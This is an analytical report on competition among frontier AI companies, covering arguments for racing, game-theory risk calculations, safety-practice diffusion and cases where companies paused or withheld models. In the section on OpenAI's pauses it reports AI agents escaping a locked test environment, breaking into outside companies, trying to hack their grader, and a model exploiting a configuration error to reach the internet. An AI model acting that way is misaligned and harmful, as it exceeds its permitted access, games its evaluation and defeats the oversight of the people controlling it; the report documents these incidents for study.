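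There is no public evidence of such a lead yet. The leading company changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, contrary to Anthropic's prediction. Companies outside the leading group have also caught up. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1. LawAI notes that the United States had appeared comfortably ahead until then. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had joined three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier.

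However, this record covers released models from a period when people still directed most of the research. A company that used a stronger model in-house could build a lead that outsiders would not see. But its rivals would also be automating their research, and they could copy its published methods and hire its staff. The leader would pull away only if its AI produced advances faster than rivals could pick them up, and no company has published data showing whether this is happening.

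### Whether a lead would bring military or political power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of 50 million members, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He asks whether whoever controlled it could gain decisive power over the world. The hypothetical is useful for thinking about extreme risks, but it assumes a large lead without examining how far ahead a real company would be.

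In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better frontier model would give a country military domination. A country also needs factories, energy, minerals, allies, logistics, and time to put a new technology to use. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. AI could be different if it found ways to disable an opponent's weapons or computers without a war, but nobody has shown that a lead of weeks would be enough.

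If AGI did bring decisive power, the company that built it might not be the one to use it, because it would also have to keep its own government from taking control. OpenAI's founders saw this early. In July 2017, Brockman described a path for OpenAI from a non-profit to a for-profit company and then to a government project, with no date set.

The AI might also escape control. Bauschard points out that a country that built AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength could not assume it would still be in charge. So the more decisive a company believes AGI will be, the more it should worry about building it badly.

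The evidence is strongest against permanent commercial lock-in. The claim about self-improvement remains open, and the claim about dominance has hardly been tested. Companies often cite the possibility of self-improvement or dominance to explain their urgency about launches whose immediate purpose is to win customers.

### "If we do not build it, others will"

In his 2015 email, Altman gave the simplest form of the argument from competitors, that AI would happen anyway, so it would be better if someone other than Google built it. Musk used similar reasoning when he launched xAI in 2023, a few months after signing an open letter calling for a pause. He said he would stop the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this was unrealistic. In 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models while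 its competitors pressed ahead (Fortune (2026)).

The argument holds only if the rival would have built the technology anyway, the new company's version is safer, and its entry does not make other companies go faster or take more risk.

The first premise was a reasonable one to hold about Google in 2015. DeepMind was already working towards AGI, and Google later invented much of the technology behind today's chatbots. But Google kept its own chatbots in-house until ChatGPT appeared. So a rival that would have developed AI anyway might still have released it later, which would have given researchers and governments more time.

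The premise about safety depends on how a company builds AI, which Amodei argued in November 2026 matters enormously. He says the probability of disaster isn't fixed, because training, safeguards and a willingness to hold a model back can all change it. This is a good reason to care who builds AI, but it doesn't show which company is safest, and a founder's confidence is a poor guide to that. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more responsible than Google. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades give some support to Anthropic and, more weakly, to OpenAI, but xAI got an F.

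The third premise is the weakest, because OpenAI's entry intensified competition from the day it was announced. That day, in December 2015, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Within three months, Musk was telling his colleagues to work with a high sense of urgency. Seven years after the announcement, ChatGPT led Google to speed up its own launches and accept more risk.

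OpenAI's openness could also have helped Google, the rival it feared. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Musk's car company Tesla, warned that publishing research might make things worse if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google. He said Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale. OpenAI later published less, which reduced this problem but made the company a more conventional competitor.

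### When a careful company makes the race safer

A worked example shows how much the third premise matters. Suppose that existing companies will build AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful company with a risk of 8% considers entering, and it has a one in three chance of winning. Only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the rivals don't change their behaviour, the total risk is

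(1/3 × 8%) + (2/3 × 20%) = 16%.

Entry therefore lowers the risk by 4 percentage points. But if the rivals respond by cutting their testing, their risk might rise to *r*. The total risk is then 8%/3 + 2*r*/3, which is below 20% only if *r* is below 26%.

The rivals' risk can rise by the difference in safety multiplied by the entrant's odds of winning. With a difference of 12 points and odds of one to two, that is 6 points. The table shows how this margin changes with the assumptions.

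| | Risk without the entrant | Risk if rivals do not change | Rivals' risk at which entry stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 20% | 16% | 26% |
| Entrant wins one time in five | 20% | 17.6% | 23% |
| Entrant's own risk is 16% | 20% | 18.7% | 22% |
| 30% chance that the rivals would never build AGI | 14% | 13.6% | 21% |
| Every company's AI could cause a catastrophe | 20% | 26.4% | 13% |

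In the fourth case, the entrant builds AGI alone if its rivals never would have. This creates some risk where there would otherwise have been none, which nearly cancels the benefit of its entry. The margin for a reaction from rivals falls from 6 points to less than 1.

The last case treats the existing companies as one source of danger and the entrant as a second, independent one. Even a careful entrant then adds to the danger just by building AGI. It can reduce the total only by making its rivals much safer, for instance by developing safeguards that they adopt. In this example, the rivals' risk would have to fall from 20% to below 13%.

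Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and a company can't observe how its rivals would have behaved if it had never entered. The example still shows that a company can be sincere about safety, and safer than its rivals, and still make the world more dangerous. A company already in the race faces a slightly different choice, because leaving may not undo the acceleration it caused by entering.

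### Katja Grace's objection and the two games

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, argued in Time in 2023 that the race to build AI differs from a classic arms race. A country can win an arms race by building more weapons than its opponent, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Even the leading company can therefore lose by rushing.

She compares the companies to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than Bob. She argues that the sprinter adds to the danger instead of replacing it.

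The usual reply is that if Bob is going to run anyway, one person's caution will not keep the ice from breaking. Grace answers that people can talk to each other, make commitments, watch whether others keep them, and ask governments to intervene. She also says the choice depends on several facts, including how much a slower pace would improve safety and how others would respond to it.

A calculation shows when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each build AGI or pause, and each is equally likely to win if both build. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 to a company and losing or a joint pause is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −9 to each company. As in the main example above, only the winner's AI can cause one. If the chance that it does is *p*, the expected value of building alone is (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*. If both build, the expected value for each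 is 0.5 − 9.5*p*. For a company that pauses while the other builds, it is −9*p*.

| Chance of catastrophe | Build alone | Both build | Pause while the rival builds | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.27 | Both prefer racing to a joint pause |
| 8% | 0.20 | −0.26 | −0.72 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.40 | −1.80 | Stag hunt |

Below about 5%, the companies would want to race, so there is no dilemma from their point of view. Between 5% and 10%, both would gain from a joint pause, but each would break it if it could. Above 10%, neither would want to build alone, so each would keep to a pause as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

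The level of risk at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the change happens at a risk of only 1%. If a company counts only its own losses and considers them equal to the gain from winning, it will want to build alone at any risk below 50%. The same race can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for shareholders and a stag hunt for people who care about everyone else.

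Grace's ice analogy fits a different version, in which each company's AI is a separate danger. If each company's AI carries a 20% risk and the rival has already started building, building is worth −2.9 to a company and pausing is worth −1.8. At that level of risk, a company does better by pausing whether or not its rival builds.

Some company leaders have made statements that fit a stag hunt. In a January 2018 email about OpenAI's strategy, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively (Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf.

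But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone to slow down and refuse to do so alone. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its prospectus, Anthropic holds that pacing has to apply across the industry, which fits either game. The two games would look different only if a company became confident that its rivals had paused, because in a stag hunt it would then pause too. No frontier AI company has yet been in that position. Even then, a company that thought the danger was small would keep building regardless of what its rivals did.

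### How companies appeal to China

American companies have also applied the argument about competitors to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the same passage, he called building it too fast reckless. In a 2026 paper on AI leadership, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead to shape the rules and norms for AI, and that American technology gives them a substantial lead in computing power.

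Amodei sees no contradiction between this and his concern about races. He told ChinaTalk that he still worried about a race, particularly if the United States and China were equally matched. This agrees with the models in which close races are the most dangerous. A clear lead could give the United States time for safety work, but only if the leading companies used it for that instead of racing each other.

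Technology companies used the same appeal before the current AI race. Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as part of an effort to head off regulation. In August 2026, Zuckerberg warned that the United States could lose its lead unless it built power supplies and data centres faster (Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*), both of which Meta needs for its own business.

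The threat from China is a poor justification for most safety shortcuts. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and judges that the safety rules under discussion would affect the race by only 1% or 2%. A 2% loss would reduce a ten-to-one advantage to 9.8 to one. The calculation is rough, because DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company could do more with its chips than many Americans expected. It also doesn't apply to a long pause by the United States alone. Even Bauschard, who criticizes the race, thinks the country can't simply stop while China continues.

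If the aim is for a democracy to lead in AI, it matters little whether OpenAI launches a week before Anthropic, since both are American. Competition between American companies could speed up the country's AI development as a whole, but it also produces discoveries that Chinese companies can copy.

The appeal could make the danger it describes more likely. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and lead it to respond. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be harmful even if no race existed, because it encourages haste and discourages cooperation. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing towards superintelligence, and that American claims of a race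 could help to start one.

The reply is that waiting for proof would be risky, since a government could hide such a project and a country that started late might not catch up. Export controls on chips are one way to act on the concern without racing. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips was the most significant factor the United States could control (Chhabra (2025)). But the controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company's support for export controls doesn't show whether its motive is security or profit.

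### Sincere belief, self-interest and the OpenAI Charter

A company would say it had to stay at the frontier whether it sincerely feared a reckless rival or wanted money and needed a respectable reason. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

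The private emails are better evidence of sincerity than public statements, and they show mixed motives. OpenAI's founders discussed dictatorship and human extinction even without a public audience. But in the 2017 email about AGI dictatorship, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions. A few months later, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". He seems to have both believed in the mission and understood its value for recruiting.

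Statements are more informative when they could hurt the company that makes them. The State of AI argues that talking about extinction carried little risk for Anthropic for years and helped set it apart from rivals. By contrast, a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Anthropic also gives up some revenue by refusing to serve companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they operate. Neither its statements nor this refusal required Anthropic to let a competitor win.

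In its Charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as one of the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

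OpenAI would lose a great deal by keeping the promise, but it could easily avoid having to. It decides which projects count as value-aligned and how close they are to AGI, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The Charter also requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge of AI, which gives it a reason to keep competing until the condition is met. Amodei's January 2026 forecast came close to the trigger's time frame, but OpenAI has never announced that Anthropic or anyone else met the condition.

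In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles* (Altman (2026)), a new statement of OpenAI's principles that left out the Charter's clause on assisting a rival, although the Charter stayed on the company's website. Earlier that month, he had written that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody had the ring (Euronews (2026)). If he is right, helping one rival to finish first would be a mistake, however careful that rival was. By the same reasoning, OpenAI can keep competing. In the new principles, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before it proceeds, but it doesn't commit to stop competing with any of those efforts.

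## The argument for a race to the top

Competition could also make AI companies safer, if a careful company attracts staff and customers that its rivals want. In November 2026, Amodei made this argument at length in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that careful practices are possible and letting market forces push other companies to adopt them, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

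### How one company could improve the others

The simplest way to spread safety methods is to publish them, so that any company can copy them. Amodei adds that publishing detailed risk analyses helps the public oversee the whole industry. He says recruitment also spreads responsible practices. Many of the people Anthropic hires tell him they came because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the press have a similar effect.

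There is independent evidence that safety attracts staff. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic team leader, recalls joining in 2024 largely because the company seemed willing to make sacrifices to address AI's risks. Jan Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, soon after criticising OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI announced a new safety committee on the day he made the move public, but it was also facing bad press then. The evidence that rivals change their practices to win back recruits is mostly Amodei's own account.

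Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. How much influence a company loses by not leading matters, because one that would have nearly as much from third place can't use the argument to justify racing for first.

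### Who adopted which practices

The table gives approximate dates for four practices. Sparse autoencoders are a tool for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. They separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can understand.

| Practice | Early adopters | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|
| System cards or similar reports | OpenAI (April 2022) | Google and Anthropic (2023), xAI (August 2025) |
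| Outside testing before release | OpenAI (from August 2022), Anthropic (by March 2023) | Google (by early 2024) |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023) | Google DeepMind (May 2024), Magic and Naver (2024), seven more by May 2025 |
| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Anthropic (October 2023) | Google DeepMind (April 2024), OpenAI (June 2024) |

Anthropic published the first safety framework, although METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR. Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight and published its framework only days before the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Governments were also pressing the companies. Before its summit in November 2023, the British government had asked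 leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would match safeguards to a model's abilities.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) says the deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. Nine of the twelve published frameworks came out after the promise, most of them close to the deadline, so the promise explains their timing better than rivalry does. But according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Anthropic's example therefore spread largely because governments took it up.

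OpenAI led on system cards, which built on a shorter format that Google researchers had proposed in 2018. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would report on their significant new models and let outsiders test them. OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing both, so imitation may explain why these practices spread early on. This promise and later the California law gave companies further reasons to continue.

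Outside testing probably owes as much to the testers as to competition. The group that became METR tested both GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023. OpenAI has since overtaken Anthropic in outside testing, as one would expect in a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a wider range of outside testers.

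Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case of companies copying a published method, since no government had asked for them. However, academic researchers had published similar work a few weeks before Anthropic did, and some of Anthropic's founders had studied interpretability at OpenAI and Google before founding the company. Copying the method also required only a small research team and delayed no launch. Google DeepMind's team gave it lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results.

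Filters against biological weapons are a harder test of the argument because they use computing power and sometimes block legitimate users. Anthropic says some companies have adopted filters like the ones it introduced in May 2025. But OpenAI had already added a monitor for biological risks to o3 in April. Both companies may have acted then because their models were becoming dangerous at about the same time.

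A newer practice could provide better evidence. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not its rivals did the same. The White House accord recommends similar steps. If other companies give evaluators this kind of access before any law requires it, and say that they lost recruits or customers over the issue, the case for a race to the top will be much stronger.

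### Copying the form without the substance

Many companies adopted safety frameworks but left out the most demanding parts. METR found in December 2025 that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities and only eight stated when the company would halt development. Cohere's framework mostly covers familiar harms such as malware and discrimination.

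*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives twelve companies' frameworks a median score of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among them on each criterion would score 54%. The gap is widest for governance, such as having an executive responsible for risk, where companies could borrow practices from other industries without any new science. If competition strongly rewarded good frameworks, we would expect companies to have copied more of each other's best clauses.

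Some companies that made the Seoul promise published no safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight such companies among the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral as having no framework. IBM and Samsung published related documents that METR does not count. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

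Companies can copy a weaker standard as easily as a stronger one. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not, GovAI hoped those companies would adopt the risk reports Anthropic had introduced at the same time, but worried they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Laws may give the frameworks more force than imitation did. Anthropic says its policy and others like it helped inform rules in California, New York and the European Union. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked measurable limits and independent audits.

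### What customers pay for

Anthropic has the highest safety grade and, by Menlo Ventures' count, the largest share of business spending. This is weak evidence that businesses pay for safety, because they may have chosen Claude for its skill at programming.

Customers have good reasons to pay for reliability and privacy, but much less reason to pay for protection against rare disasters, because that protection mostly benefits other people. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The safeguard is worth $10 million a year to society, but a business that would suffer a millionth of the damage gains only $10 a year from it. That business would choose a slightly cheaper model without the safeguard.

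Customers' wishes can even conflict with protecting others. Zarkesh complains that Anthropic gave in to competitive pressure when it reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", under which it doesn't store a business customer's data. Customers value that privacy, but stored conversations can help a company detect misuse.

Government procurement can encourage safety or discourage it. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost a contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

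Insurers could charge companies more for rare dangers, but some have tried to avoid covering them. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Insurers at Lloyd's of London sell cover for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This cover gives companies a reason to make AI reliable, but does little to prevent disasters that hurt outsiders.

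Liability often falls on the business that uses the AI. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong advice about a discount. Families have also sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged suicides. Suits like these give AI companies a direct reason to protect their users, but they address harms with an identifiable victim and defendant.

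### Tsoy's model of safety spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much safety businesses would buy in such a market. One provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The system lowers each firm's costs but sometimes makes mistakes, which lose the firm money or damage its reputation. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training helps every firm, whereas a firm's own training helps only that firm.

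In a simple version, mistakes cost a firm *b*/*N* for each unit it sells, where *N* is the number of examples used to train its chatbot to be safe. Each example costs *λ*. If *A* is the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by 1, the firm minimises *Ab*/*N* + *λN*, which gives

*N* = √(*Ab*/*λ*).

A firm with lower costs gains partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firms as a group gain nothing from this, so each spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. If their products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm uses 29% more training examples than is best for the industry when there are two firms, and 91% more when there are five.

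But the level that is best for the industry also falls as the number of firms grows, because each firm sells less and has less to lose from mistakes. With five firms instead of two, each firm uses 20% fewer examples and makes 25% more mistakes per sale. Competition can therefore lead firms to spend more than is best for the industry while giving their customers a less safe product.

The provider may spend too little, because it profits from safety only through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it charges a flat fee, has half the bargaining power, and trains on *n* examples that are worth only as much as √*n* of a firm's own. If the firms still do some training themselves, the provider uses about a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying for more examples, but each negotiates alone.

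In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum would raise safety spending, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and considers only one provider, so the model can't show whether rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI makes either of them safer. The model supports the narrower claim that competing businesses will pay to avoid everyday mistakes.

### Did Anthropic make the race faster?

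Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents for safety and transparency, but finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect on the world. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh argues that this pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on the same goal, and that Chinese companies advanced faster by training on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

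Zarkesh also sees a source of bias in Anthropic's distrust of other companies, which Anthropic uses to justify part of its speed. If Anthropic thought better of them, its speed would be harder to defend. Thompson (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively.

Amodei answered a similar critic, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, in October 2026. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's $500 billion in deals for computing power and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the deals ordinary business and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment better. He also listed choices that had lost the company money or political support, including its strict biological filters and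 its backing for California's law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of these choices.

These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but they don't show how it affected its rivals. Anthropic can't have started the race, because Google responded to ChatGPT before Anthropic had released a chatbot. It has probably added more pressure in 2026, as the company closest to OpenAI in the business market.

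For a careful company's entry to make the race safer, rivals must copy enough of its safeguards to outweigh the risk its entry adds. In the earlier example, if its entry pushes its rivals' risk of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 30%, the total risk rises from 20% to 22.7%. If the rivals also copy safeguards that remove a fifth of their risk, the total falls to 18.7%, below the original 20%. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early forum post, similarly argued that reaching AGI a few months or years sooner could be worthwhile if safety solutions arrived sooner by a larger margin.

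Nobody has measured either effect. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but considers the company's strategy deeply flawed. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and plans to use its lead for safety research, but will probably be less than a month ahead.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), a longtime critic of AI development, argues that being safer than the competition is not enough. He says a company that chooses to build such a dangerous technology must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary. Amodei's November proposals for compulsory testing and limits on the pace of AI are an attempt to do that, though Soares doubts that Anthropic is trying hard enough.

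Zarkesh worries most that distrust will prevent the companies from agreeing to slow down together. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which could be a basis for shared limits. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure was easy to game. Zarkesh had already warned that there would be reasonable objections to almost any measure, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate such objections from its commercial interests.

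## Cases in which companies slowed down or held a model back

Several AI companies have withheld finished models or postponed training while their rivals carried on, so the industry's common claim that no company can slow down alone is false if taken literally. Most of these delays lasted only weeks, and few hurt the company in ways that outsiders can see.

### GPT-2, the first Claude and the pause letter

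In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the delay did it little commercial harm.

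Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up AI development. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's executives had hurried partly because they heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, and rumours of the unreleased model may have helped to start it. When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT already led among consumers. This is the best example of a company giving up a possible first-mover advantage, although nobody knew in 2022 how popular chatbots would become.

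In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company agreed. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

### Claude Mythos Preview

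On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. The restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards.

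Epoch AI's June review partly supported Anthropic's reason. Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

OpenAI did not wait, and released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It later gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to selected customers before everyone else. The US government had requested the limited release of Sol, but OpenAI also seems to have been following Anthropic's careful example.

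The nine weeks all fell in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic still took in more than $11.5 billion that quarter, compared with OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to the Yicai article *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Anthropic might have earned more by selling Mythos to everyone, but it had other strong models to sell in the meantime.

### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking ability, and according to Amodei, they also tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds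 of billions of dollars in damage.

On 7 August, OpenAI halted any work on its forthcoming Astra model that was not covered by stronger security controls, because Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, according to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练* (2026). On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Some of the paused work had already resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's safety framework already required a halt for Critical models, so the company was partly keeping an earlier promise.

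The pause had little visible effect on launches. Altman said it would delay later releases rather than the next ones, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 two days earlier.

That month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which exposed several previously unknown flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause in training doesn't have to interrupt sales. On 29 September, two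 days before training resumed, OpenAI presented a large set of new products, including a personal assistant.

These pauses came at a difficult time for OpenAI. Its revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters, but its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and 刘 reports that some investors were disappointed by how far it lagged behind Anthropic. In September, Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do, though the weak results may also have been a reason. OpenAI could still raise money privately, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

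### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made enough progress by January.

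Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several other steps. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on better models.

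The 14-day wait matters because AI now does much of the work of improving AI. Suppose Anthropic finishes a stronger model every eight weeks, roughly its average interval between launches over the past year. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would spend a quarter of their time using the previous model. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which would keep Anthropic's researchers always at least one model behind.

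Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using his AI Futures Project model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Keeping up the 14-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Both could be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives.

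Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and a single day's price can't show what investors thought of the delay. In early December it was still too soon to tell whether rivals would respond.

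### Attempts to slow down together

In summer 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the staff were not simply acting against their managers.

Public criticism from inside the companies grew in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought both it and OpenAI were acting irresponsibly.

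Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. By pacing he means taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, rather than stopping training. He proposed three steps:

- Every company gives outside evaluators the same ongoing access that Anthropic has promised.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
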